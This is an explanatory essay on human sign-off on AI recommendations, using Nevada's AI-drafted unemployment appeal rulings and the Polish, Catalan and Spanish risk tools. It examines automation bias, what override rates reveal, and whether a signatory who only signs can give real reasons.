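# Human sign-off on AI recommendations and the legitimacy of decisions

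## What is a nominal sign-off, and which requirements is it meant to meet?

In human sign-off on AI recommendations, an AI system prepares a decision about someone and an authorised person approves it before it takes effect. Courts, government agencies, employers and insurers use versions of this arrangement. The system may score a defendant's risk of reoffending, rank job applicants or propose that an insurer refuse a claim, and a judge, manager or claims officer then approves the result. Institutions use the system because it is fast, and they keep a person involved partly because the law often requires it and partly because many people think a human should decide such things. The person's review can range from a fresh look at the whole file to a single click.

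### The Nevada appeals tool

Nevada's system for unemployment appeals shows most of the difficulties. When a claimant appeals a decision about benefits, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written decision within 30 days. The pandemic raised weekly claims from a usual 20,000 to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000.

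The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) planned to use a text-generating model from Google to draft rulings, based on the hearing transcript, the case documents, Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it and issues the decision. A referee who disagrees revises it, and DETR looks into the discrepancy, as its director, Christopher Sewell, explained in Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* in 2024. DETR wanted to issue decisions faster. Its IT administrator, Carl Stanfield, said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that a referee needed three hours on average to go over a hearing and write the decision, while the model could produce a ruling within five minutes.

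Accounts of the project's progress conflict. In May 2025 Route Fifty described the tool as part of daily work. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), which the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) entered for an award from the national association of state chief information officers, dated the project from April 2024 and claimed that it cut turnaround time by up to 75%. Yet in March 2026 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the tool would launch "in the coming weeks", after a long delay over accuracy. In tests on old appeals it had at times referred to the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some documents; Sewell said both faults were gone. The 2025 claims probably describe trials, and award entries are written to promote a project. In the latest report, *Lawmakers propose oversight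 for state, local agencies using AI* (3 September 2026), Lyle describes DETR as using the tool. State senator Dina Neal says nobody has yet reviewed where the system failed or where automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even against contrary evidence) occurred. A bill on the subject goes to the legislative session that opens in February 2027.

The five-minute figure covers only the model's drafting, whereas the three-hour figure covered all of a referee's work after the hearing. Stanfield told Route Fifty that the referee's check takes another three to five minutes, but by March 2026 a DETR spokesperson said it took 10 to 30. With a 30-minute check, an average appeal would still take about 35 minutes instead of three hours, but the tool would save no time on the simplest appeals, which a referee can finish unaided in ten minutes.

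Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that the time savings only happen "if the review is very cursory". That slightly overstates the case, since much of the three hours must have been spent looking up law and writing the letter from scratch. But by Stanfield's own account hearings can last five hours, and nobody can review five hours of testimony in 30 minutes. A referee who keeps to DETR's times has to rely on memory of the hearing or on the draft.

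Google's contract sets a success rate of 90 percent, which means that state workers judge nine drafts in ten correct. At that rate, a referee who reviews a hundred drafts has about ten wrong ones to find. A court may not be able to correct any that the referee misses, because a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact, as Elizabeth Carmona of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo.

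### Signing and deciding

A sign-off is the formal act by which an authorised person, the signatory, approves a recommendation so that it takes effect. The person affected is whoever stands to gain or lose a benefit, their liberty, a job or a claim. A sign-off is nominal, or a rubber stamp, when the signatory approves the recommendation without assessing the case themselves. It is a real review when the signatory assesses the case first and could have withheld approval because of that assessment.

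Neither the speed of a sign-off nor its agreement with the AI's draft shows whether the signatory reviewed the case. A Nevada referee who listened to the witnesses, became sure that the claimant had quit for good cause, and then found the same conclusion in the draft can sign within a minute and still have reviewed the case. Another referee may spend half an hour checking that the statutes in the draft exist and that the sums add up, without ever asking whether the claimant should win. This is only proofreading, and it would miss the fault found in DETR's tests, where the tool overlooked information in the file, because the draft doesn't show what was left out. Other signatories read and assess every file but have orders to approve regardless, so their assessment doesn't help the person affected.

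*Rubber Stamps* (2025), by the legal scholar Adam Samaha, examines the practice across government. Its abstract, reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, describes someone with formal authority "following the views of another actor without serious second thought". In a March 2026 review for Jotwell, Daniel Walters sets out the underlying distinction between formal authority, which is signing off, and actual power, which is doing the work and deciding.

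A referee who hears an appeal, works out the answer and signs it has both the authority and the power to decide, and Samaha calls that independent judgment. Delegation gives both to somebody else. Walters's example is the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts for decades left the reading of unclear statutes to the agencies that administered them. With a rubber stamp, the person who signs keeps the authority, but the power to decide moves to whoever prepares the decision.

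The distinction matters in Nevada because formal delegation would have to happen openly. Someone would have to propose giving the tool's rulings legal force of their own, and legislators could refuse. If referees sign whatever the tool produces, it gains the same power without a vote. Neal's complaint to Lyle that departments had brought in AI "without statutory action" comes close to this point, though she was speaking of AI in government generally.

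Walters notes that many real arrangements could pass for either delegation or rubber-stamping, and that much depends on how thoughtless the review is. A referee might exercise independent judgment in the morning and be rubber-stamping by late afternoon, and the signed rulings would look alike. An AI adviser complicates this further, because a director could audit the tool carefully, conclude that it is reliable, and then approve its rulings in batches without opening a file. Those sign-offs would be nominal, because the director thought seriously about the tool but not about any claimant. This may still be a sensible way to run an office, and Samaha thinks the case against rubber-stamping is weaker than its reputation suggests.

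### Gates and switches

Officials usually respond to this worry by saying that no decision is issued without human involvement. Sewell gave Gizmodo that assurance, and according to DETR's award entry, referees keep "full authority and accountability" for every decision. These statements describe the human's causal role in a decision, which Baum and Laux (2026) analyze in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.

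Baum and Laux start from two phrases that engineers and lawyers use loosely, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, so the person works as a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and that person can step in to stop or change one, so the person works as a switch. On an older scale of automation, the difference is only one more increment. At the fifth level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the sixth the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. For Baum and Laux, the human's role changes in kind between those two levels.

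Nevada's sign-off is a gate, because the claimant gets no ruling unless the referee acts. It would be a switch if each draft took effect after two days unless a referee objected. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". The test is only what would have happened had the referee not signed. Whether the referee judged anything depends on what would have happened had the draft been wrong. If the referee would have signed it anyway, the signature was necessary for the ruling but contributed nothing to its content.

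A person can also provide a safeguard without making a causal difference to a decision. Baum and Laux consider someone at a switch who watches closely and lets a sound decision through. The decision would have been issued anyway, but the person would have intervened if it had been defective. An attentive veto-holder may therefore protect a claimant better than an inattentive approver, although only the approver is causally necessary. Baum and Laux likewise say that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without real judgment, has not become an overseer.

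Two reviewers in the same causal position may differ in whether they form a view independently of the system or through it. Baum and Laux test this by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgment by other means. A Nevada referee who sat through the hearing could have. That advantage shrinks if weeks have passed and the referee's picture of the testimony now comes mostly from the model's summary. A reviewer who never met the claimant and sees only a score and a paragraph of explanation may have no independent basis for a judgment, however hard they think.

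### What legitimacy means here

Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide. Sociologists, following Max Weber, often use the word for people's belief that a ruler has that right. The question about sign-off concerns the right itself, which a decision-maker can have without people believing so, or lack even when they firmly believe it.

Legitimacy is also separate from accuracy. A referee who holds the office and hears both sides makes a legitimate decision even if they get the law wrong and a court ought to correct it, whereas a stranger who reads the same file and gets the law right has not decided the case. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that states should use these tools only if they are "as good as or better than a human". That is a reasonable test of accuracy, but a tool could pass it without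 anybody having settled who is entitled to rule on the claim.

Fairness overlaps more with legitimacy. An official who refuses to hear one side may lose the right to decide that case. But a tool could treat like cases alike and still have no right to decide any of them, and a lawful official can be unfair within the limits of the office. Acceptance also differs from legitimacy, since a claimant who has waited months for money may gladly take a favourable ruling from anyone. DETR's award entry lists faster payment, greater consistency and public trust among the tool's benefits. Even if all of these benefits are real, a critic such as Senator Edgar Flores, who told Lyle that he wants a human "ultimately" making these decisions, could accept them all and still object.

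### Four grounds for wanting a human

People often give four arguments for human sign-off: a human can give reasons, has standing, can be held to account, and can feel for the person affected. A signature may meet some of these requirements better than others, depending on whether they concern the outcome, the process, or the person who decides. It does not change the outcome, meaning the ruling and the text that comes with it. A signature at the end also cannot put an assessment into a process that had none. It has a better chance of meeting requirements about the person who decides, because signatures are meant to tie a ruling to a person.

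Reason-giving is the duty to tell the person affected why the decision went as it did, so that they can understand and contest it. If the letter only has to contain adequate reasons, the requirement applies to the outcome, and the model's draft may meet it before the referee does anything. But the letter may have to state the considerations that actually led the decision-maker to the decision. In that case the requirement applies to the process, and a referee who signs without reading the reasons is giving somebody else's explanation, or one that doesn't describe anyone's thinking.

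Standing is the right to decide or to condemn. It comes from an office, such as the referee's, or from belonging to the same moral community as the person affected. Standing is the requirement a nominal sign-off seems most able to meet, because it attaches to the person, and a referee holds the office even without reading the file. But whether holding the office is enough depends on what power it gives. That may be a power to make rulings valid by signing them, or a power to judge appeals, which a referee who never judges them has not used.

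Accountability means having to answer for a decision and being liable to consequences for it. This too attaches to the person, and a signature at least gives a complainant a name. The name is enough to sanction the referee. To answer for a ruling, though, the referee must be able to say something about how it was reached, so the process matters again.

Empathy is the capacity to understand the affected person's situation from their point of view and to take it into account. It is part of the decision process and has to occur in the signatory while the case is still open, so it is hard to see how a signature could stand in for it. In Nevada the hearing might supply it, since the referee has at least listened to the claimant. Flores told Lyle that lawmakers had heard of people who lost benefits, asked to speak to an actual person during the appeal, and couldn't.

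## How often do human reviewers approve without real review?

According to Senator Neal, nobody has yet checked where automation bias occurred in Nevada's system. The usual measure of how often reviewers disagree with a tool is the override rate, the share of recommendations they change or reject. In the Polish and Spanish systems, which have been in use for longer, it is about 5% at most. Widespread rubber-stamping would produce rates like these, but so would a good tool with careful reviewers. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how each office worked.

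### Records from the field

Polish employment offices had the lowest rate. They used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles by "employment potential", from 2014 to 2019 according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). A counsellor interviewed each person and entered answers to 16 questions. The program took eight more answers, such as age and length of unemployment, from its own records and calculated the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that about a third of the unemployed were assigned the lowest profile, which excluded them from the regular support programmes, and that nobody could appeal.

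Counsellors could change a profile, and according to the labour ministry they did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. The figures are compatible because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and 0.58% of 234 is one or two profiles. So about half the counsellors had disagreed with the program at some point, but they hardly ever did so again.

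Counsellors also had little time to form a view. Interviews in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, or seven to eight hours of interviewing. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions.

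Still, the 0.58% doesn't show that counsellors simply followed the software. The person being profiled couldn't see the list of possible answers, so the counsellor decided how to word each question and which option best matched the reply. The list of obstacles to finding work, for instance, didn't include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the person's only problem was having no address, and poor self-presentation if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the automatic score.

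A counsellor who has already decided where someone belongs can choose answers that produce that result, without ever overriding the tool. The Polish tool therefore probably left counsellors more power than the override rate suggests. This did little for unemployed people, who could neither see nor correct those answers. Some of them got a human judgment, though a hurried and hidden one, and the records don't show which people did.

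Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, self-harm, be violent in prison or break the terms of prison leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview the prisoner and enter the risk factors, and the program rates each risk as low, medium or high. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 100 of the roughly 750 people who worked with it daily were validators, who decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice administration, said that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's result "in 95% of cases, if not more". He gave this as an estimate in an interview, so it deserves less weight than the Polish count.

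Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychology professor who helped create RisCanvi, told AlgorithmWatch that staff take account of things the program misses. He said they wouldn't judge an illiterate prisoner and an industrial engineer from the same country alike, whatever result RisCanvi gave. If Camps is right, though, the validators acted on such differences in at most one case in twenty. Staff may also consider these differences when they enter the risk factors or later, when they advise on a prisoner's release.

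That later stage matters because the risk level does not itself decide anyone's liberty. Camps pointed out that a prisoner with a low level may stay in prison and one with a high level may leave. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) explains that the level supports the staff's evaluations, which judges consider when ruling on parole or on changes to the conditions of a sentence. The 95% covers only the first of these steps. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) argues that judges defer to the score almost completely, but it relies on other legal scholars' arguments and does not count rulings.

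Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for gender violence will attack the woman again. It assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the protection she receives. Citing a 2022 audit by the research organisation Eticas, Martínez Cristóbal reports that officers changed about 5% of the scores, and he calls their discretion marginal. But he also reports that officers may only raise a score, so the 5% includes only scores that they considered too low and raised. Even with that restriction, they disagreed with the system nearly nine times as often as the Polish counsellors did. Whether they raised scores often enough depends on how many were too low.

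Evidence on private employers comes from a report that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published on 31 March 2026 after looking into how more than 30 employers use automated decision-making in recruitment. According to A&O Shearman's summary, *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026), employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. "Often" is vague, and these employers may not be typical. But the regulator examined the oversight itself, whereas the Polish and Spanish figures only count how often people agreed with a machine. It also found that employers did not consistently let candidates challenge decisions and that many told them too little about the use of automated tools. Rejected applicants in that position are unlikely to uncover mistakes that the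 employer missed.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewer A reads the files and changes 30 recommendations, 25 of which were wrong. Reviewer B reads nothing and changes 30 at random to avoid looking idle. On average, 1.5 of those will have been wrong. Both reviewers have an override rate of 3%, but their error-catch rates (the share of wrong recommendations that they change or reject) are 50% for A and, on average, 3% for B.

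B also introduces errors. If each case has only two possible outcomes, changing a correct recommendation makes it wrong, and B changes 28.5 correct ones on average.

| Reviewer | Recommendations changed | Errors caught | Correct ones spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who reads the files | 30 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| B, who changes 30 at random | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 77 |
| C, who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

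People would be better off with C, who never opens a file, than with B. An office that looked only at override rates would see no difference between A and B and would worry about C.

The override rate does, however, limit the share of errors that reviewers can catch, which can be no higher than the override rate divided by the system's error rate. With a 3% override rate and a 5% error rate, the limit is 60%, and A came fairly close to it. Counsellors in the Polish offices changed 0.58% of profiles, so they caught at most 5.8% of the errors if one profile in ten was wrong, and at most 29% if one in fifty was. They could have caught every error only if the program was right more than 99.4% of the time, which is hard to believe of a five-minute questionnaire with no option for homelessness. Counsellors may have prevented some errors through the answers they entered, which the override rate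 doesn't count. A high agreement rate proves that many errors got through when the tool is clearly mediocre, but it proves little when the tool is very accurate or its accuracy is unknown.

RisCanvi is one of the few tools for which outsiders have compared scores with later events. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm by Dribia Data Research, found that on the full scale of 43 risk factors, RisCanvi had given a low or medium level to 72.29% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently and a high level to 9.93% of those who did not. The auditors put the general frequency of the events that RisCanvi predicts at about 5%. If that rate holds for violent reoffending, 50 of 1,000 prisoners would reoffend violently, and 36 of them would have had a low or medium level. About 94 of the other 950 would have had a high level, so about 130 scores would turn out wrong. Validators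 who change one score in twenty would change 50 of the 1,000, so they could correct at most 38% of the wrong scores, even if they chose perfectly.

This sum is rough, and it depends on what counts as an error. A 2014 official report cited by AlgorithmWatch counted both medium and high risk levels as warnings. By that measure, RisCanvi flagged 77% of reoffenders, but also 43% of the people who did not reoffend. A prediction can also turn out wrong even if nobody made a mistake. A prisoner who seemed safe to everyone who met him may attack someone a year after release, and no validator could have caught that. This doesn't excuse all the misses, since Singh and Castillo built significantly more accurate models using a dataset 17 times larger than the one behind RisCanvi. But an error-catch rate is easier to define for Nevada's rulings, because a draft that cites the wrong statute is already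 wrong when it is written.

The success rate in Google's contract depends on state workers' own judgment of the drafts, so an error they overlook counts as a success. If they approved every draft without reading it, the measured success rate would be 100 percent.

### Experiments

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. Much of the early work was on aviation. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. Their sincere account of their own practice did not match what they did, and an agency's assurance that its staff would never follow the system blindly may be just as unreliable.

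Psychologists call what the pilots did an error of commission, since they followed a wrong instruction. People make an error of omission when they miss something because the system didn't point it out, as when a Nevada referee signs a draft that leaves out a witness's testimony. Adding a colleague may not help much, because in experiments teams did no better than people working alone at noticing irregularities the automation had missed.

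Habitual reliance on AI makes human review worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Spatola draws on his own experiments comparing AI systems that gave people a direct answer with systems that helped them think the problem through. Direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and when the system later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Signatories are in a similar position to the people given direct answers, since they receive finished answers, most of them right. Spatola is writing for policymakers and gives no effect sizes, so his article supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

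Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that found explanations reduce over-reliance on AI only under certain conditions. Checking the explanation has to take less effort than doing the task unaided, and people need a real incentive to check. Nevada's drafts include reasons because a ruling must contain them. But it is easier for a referee to sign a draft whose reasons seem plausible than to test them, because testing them means going back to the evidence and the law, which is much of the work of deciding the appeal.

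Some experimental findings are more encouraging. In one study, participants, including professionals who use RisCanvi at work, predicted reoffending and then revised their predictions with the tool's help. Its support made every group's predictions more accurate, although only the specifically recruited participants gained significantly compared with those hired through an online crowdsourcing service. The professionals didn't want a fully automated system, but they valued the tool for training and for double-checking their own predictions in difficult cases.

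In that experiment, people made their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's. In a sign-off, the reviewer usually sees the draft before thinking about the case. The order may well explain why the tool helped in the experiment, but the participants also had no backlog to clear, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Spatola found in earlier work that advice from a human expert moved people's judgments more than advice from an algorithm. Some of what we call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to anyone who seems knowledgeable. A manager who signs whatever the software proposes might sign a trusted deputy's proposals with even less hesitation.

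### Why reviewers go along

Caseload is the obvious cause, and the Polish interview times are clear evidence of it. Martínez Cristóbal likewise attributes the low rate in VioGén largely to overworked police units. Even a rushed counsellor could have changed a profile in seconds if that only meant ticking another box, but the Polish ministry required anyone who did so to type a justification. A counsellor who accepted the profile had to write nothing. The software also showed a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registers all changes, and the ministry could then inspect them. VioGén also requires officers to write an additional report if they disagree with the score.

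Requiring counsellors to give a reason for overriding the program could help prevent the problems that partly led Polish policymakers to introduce it. They thought counsellors' own choices were arbitrary, varied from place to place and favoured the clients who were easiest to help. But if only disagreement needs a reason, the busiest staff will agree most often, whatever is in the file. The rule also means that the records should explain a counsellor's thinking for the 0.58% of Polish profiles that were overridden, but contain no evidence that anyone considered the other 99.42%.

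In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a person's profile if they sensed a discrepancy between the person's attitude and answers. This presented the override mainly as a defence against unemployed people who might cheat, which probably helps explain why counsellors rarely used it to correct the program.

Martínez Cristóbal puts more weight on blame. An official who departs from the score and is wrong answers for it alone, while one who follows a wrong score can point to the protocol. One of his examples is an officer who lowers an abuser's risk level shortly before the man attacks again, but by his own account VioGén doesn't let officers lower the level. Fear of blame should push them to raise it, yet they did so in only about 5% of cases. Workload and the extra report explain that better. The argument from blame works much better for Catalan judges,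 who can grant leave to a prisoner with a high score and may face press coverage if he reoffends.

Reviewers may also lack the information they need to challenge a recommendation. The Catalan validators judge a risk level from data that other people entered, and Dribia Data Research found that the software behind RisCanvi had no documentation, so any question about it had to go to one consultant at an outside supplier. In Poland, the ministry refused to disclose the scoring algorithm until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. Reviewers who can't find out how a tool weighs the facts will struggle to say where it went wrong, even if the result looks odd.

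Sometimes nobody looks for missing information that is easy to get. On 14 July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. A facial recognition program had identified her. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The program's manufacturer says that trained police officers must independently corroborate a match. Vagle (2026) writes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that it is unclear how much corroboration took place before the warrant for her extradition.

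Vagle discusses the Lipps case in terms of "cognitive surrender", a recent name for accepting a machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. He says that wrongful arrests of this kind happen with "unnerving frequency" and lists several, but his list can't give a rate because it includes only the mistakes that came to light. The case does show that an easily caught error can still get past several people. Polish counsellors at least had the person sitting opposite them, whereas checking in the Lipps case would have required a phone call.

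People watch a system less closely the longer it performs well, which researchers on automation call learned carelessness. Suppose the system in the earlier example improves, so that 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong instead of 50, and reviewer A comes to trust it and catches 5% of the errors instead of half. Even if A no longer overturns any correct recommendations, A's review now prevents one wrong decision in every 2,000 cases. The people affected are still better off, because about 10 decisions per 1,000 are wrong instead of 30. The office's figures would therefore show only improvement, even though A's sign-off had become almost entirely nominal.

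*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how some reviewers, in this case judges, resisted an instrument that scores the risk of reoffending. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had already drawn critical public testimony on the subject. The judges probably resisted partly because they have to pass a sentence whatever the score is, so ignoring it takes no extra work. A Polish counsellor who wanted to change a profile, by contrast, had to write a justification that the ministry might read. Judges are also used to deciding for themselves, and they don't have 234 people to process at five minutes each.

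## Can a person who only signs give the reasons?

Polish counsellors had to write down reasons only when they overrode the program. In Nevada, every ruling must contain reasons, and the model writes them. A claimant who loses an appeal therefore receives a ruling with findings, statutes and an explanation, signed by a referee who may not have thought about any of them.

Whether the referee has given the claimant reasons depends on how much the duty to give reasons demands. At the least, the letter has to state some. The claimant can also expect the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the decision, and expect somebody to believe them and be able to defend them under challenge, or revise them if they turn out to be wrong.

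### Stating reasons

Language models can easily produce a statement of reasons, and this would sometimes be an improvement. American appeal courts reject many cases in a single line. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, imagines a court that has an AI system review the record and write the losing party an explanation. The explanation would show the party which rule and facts counted, and a lawyer could use it to look for mistakes, whoever wrote it.

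For some decisions, that may be all anyone needs. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that most legal decisions need human reasoners, but he makes an exception for simple cases with low stakes. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), he writes that a driver filmed passing a red light can't reasonably demand a full explanation of the ticket, and that a computer can describe what happened. Someone who applies online for a sport fishing licence doesn't need a full explanation either. Even in these cases, which he thinks are relatively rare, he wants people to be able to appeal to a person reasonably soon and reasonably nearby.

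In harder cases, reasons may lose value as they become easier to produce. A well-argued ruling used to be some evidence that the law supported the result, because arguing well for a bad result takes skill and time. Re predicts that once anyone can generate a persuasive opinion for almost any side of a contested case, readers may stop reading opinions and instead judge a ruling by who made it, which groups applaud it and its likely consequences. He offers this as speculation about courts, but the same could happen with benefit letters. A claimant who is refused learns little from a well-written letter if he knows the office could have produced an equally well-written one in his favour.

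### Reasons that produced the decision

The imagined explanations for one-line rejections are weak because the system writes them to justify a result the judges have already reached. Re notes that such an explanation might have nothing to do with the actual basis for the decision. He also worries that a biased judge could use the same tools to hide that basis.

Pasquale and Malgieri see the same problem in benefits administration. An agency could score claims by how closely their wording resembles that of claims it has approved before. The score can speed up a claim without anyone being able to say in ordinary terms why that claim deserved faster treatment. Staff might then ask a generative model for a rationale. The rationale would sound plausible, but it would only be a guess about a score that came from patterns of words.

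Nevada's tool is harder to judge because it produces the recommendation and the reasons together, from the transcript and the documents. The analysis may well influence the conclusion, but a referee can't tell that from the draft, which would read just as well if it didn't.

However the model reached its recommendation, a referee who signs without assessing the case issues the ruling because the tool recommended it and is usually right, or because forty more drafts are waiting. An honest letter to the claimant would give that as the reason, and he could fairly reply that it has nothing to do with why he left his job.

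The gap between stated and actual reasons matters most when someone refutes a stated reason. For example, a ruling might refuse a man benefits because he resigned, and he might then prove that his employer dismissed him. If the finding that he resigned led to the ruling, the ruling should now change. If someone generated the finding to justify a refusal already decided, the office can generate another letter that refuses him on a different ground. He could keep disproving reasons for months without getting closer to being paid.

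### Are human reasons any better?

Many philosophers doubt that people explain their decisions better than machines do. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a defence of opaque algorithmic tools, argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. This is known as the equal opacity argument. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and we accept the respectable reasons they make up afterwards. Rejecting a machine's explanation because it was also produced after the fact would therefore be a double standard.

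The argument relies on psychology experiments. In one, researchers showed people photographs of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people noticed nothing and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. A referee who explains why she disbelieved a witness might be doing the same.

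One answer comes from philosophical work on mindshaping, in which giving a reason influences what a person does afterwards. A recruiter who says she turned someone down for lack of experience may be wrong about what moved her, but she has committed herself to that reason. If she hires an even less experienced person for the same kind of job the next week, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Since she has learned to expect that, she will tend to keep to what she said, and the reason will help produce her later decisions even if it played no part in the first.

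Follow-ups to the photograph experiment fit this account. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they went on choosing the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally picked. In a similar experiment, people rated statements about policy and then received false feedback about which side they had taken. Many adopted the new position, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had argued for it.

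Software that explains another system's output normally has no such effect. It builds a simplified model of the system from outside, and that model doesn't change how the system decides. If a program predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity but its explanation gives age as the reason, because age is correlated with ethnicity in the records, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A judge who wrongly claimed to rely on age, however, could start doing so.

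This reply shows that people can be more transparent than machines, but not that they usually are. People often fail to live up to what they said, and the philosophers who made the reply knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. The reply also works best where others are watching for inconsistency, and a single unemployment claimant sees only his own letter.

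Signing somebody else's reasons may not commit the signatory in the same way. If she hasn't read them, it can't, because she can't keep to reasons she doesn't know she gave. If she has read them, the signature may bind her a little, since a lawyer who represents many claimants could compare two of the signatory's rulings and ask why she treated similar resignations differently. But the people in the experiments had to explain their choices in their own words, which a signatory doesn't have to do.

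Even if the referee does commit herself to a reason, it may not carry over to her next ruling. The recruiter applies her stated reason the next time she chooses, but a referee who states a reason on Monday gets a draft on Tuesday that the model produced without any information about her commitment. Her commitment will affect Tuesday's ruling only if she checks the draft against it, and then she is actually reviewing the case. The model may use Monday's ruling as another past appeal, but it would do so whether or not she meant what she signed.

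The experiments also suggest that having signatories explain their decisions afterwards may not fix nominal sign-off. Some people came to sincerely defend views that the experimenters had covertly given them. A referee who signs first and has to explain later might convince herself of a ruling that she never assessed.

### Does the law need human reasoners?

In a nominal sign-off, the signatory has, by definition, not assessed the case herself. She may be able to read the letter aloud to the claimant, but when he asks why his evidence made no difference, she can only search the letter for an answer, because she has no view of her own to defend or revise.

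If a Nevada referee signs a ruling without reading it, its reasons are no better than those in a fully automated ruling. According to *No Human Required*, a critique by the campaign group epicenter.works, a draft Austrian law would let authorities issue binding decisions without a human ever reviewing the particular outcome, and it treats generative AI the same way as simple rule-based software. An Austrian ruling of this kind could contain the same text as the referee's, and in both cases nobody involved would have reached its conclusions. The referee's signature might still matter for other reasons, but it would not improve the explanation.

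Pasquale thinks that this should trouble us even if the text is good, because a legal opinion should reflect the decision-maker's intellectual and emotional engagement with the case as well as transmit information. He therefore wants the reasons to come from human reasoners, who in many cases should give them in response to the arguments of the person affected.

Pasquale has two replies to the objection that judges already sign what their clerks have drafted, so a model would just be another clerk. The first is that clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have some experience of, whereas a generative model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The second is that the comparison may not matter, because some laws, such as the Australian duty to consider, require decision-makers to apply their own minds to what people submitted. A clerk's summary wouldn't satisfy such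 a duty either.

The reply about prediction seems weaker, because how a model produces text doesn't settle whether the reasons in the text are good, and Pasquale himself expects models to get better at simulating legal reasoning. The other reply would hold however much models improved, since it concerns what the official did. But a difference between clerks and models also counts in his favour. When a judge signs a clerk's draft unread, the clerk has at least thought about the case and the judge can ask the clerk about it, whereas nobody has thought about the case when a referee signs a model's draft unread.

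Other legal academics think such demands are excessive. In Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), Jacob Livingston Slosser, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt propose that administration should meet "the human standard of reason giving, no more, no less". They point out that lawyers ask for a decision's legal basis, so that people can challenge the decision or apply again, and never ask how the official's brain produced it or how the official overcame their own biases.

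Slosser and his colleagues give the example of a caseworker who handles applications for a social benefit. She compares a new application with past ones and predicts whether it is more like those that succeeded or those that failed. If she refuses it, the applicant usually gets standard text citing the rules, a vague sentence about not meeting the criteria, and instructions for an appeal. If that is lawful when she writes it, they see no reason to demand more when a machine does. The agency also remains fully responsible, and people can question it in ordinary language.

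This is a good answer to anyone who wants to see a model's weights, but a weaker one to Pasquale, who asks that a person respond to the applicant's arguments. The human standard seems to include that already. If people can question an agency in ordinary language, someone at the agency has to know the answer. The caseworker's letter may be vague, but she looked at the application, and if the applicant calls, she can usually say what was missing. An agency that sent the same vague letter but had no one who knew the application would fall short of the human standard.

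The design in the Verfassungsblog article requires quite a lot of human judgment. It is called an administrative Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a computer's answers from a person's. A human official and a machine each draft a decision on the same case. A senior civil servant, who doesn't know which draft is which, bases the final decision on the more convincing one, and that decision is added to the machine's training data.

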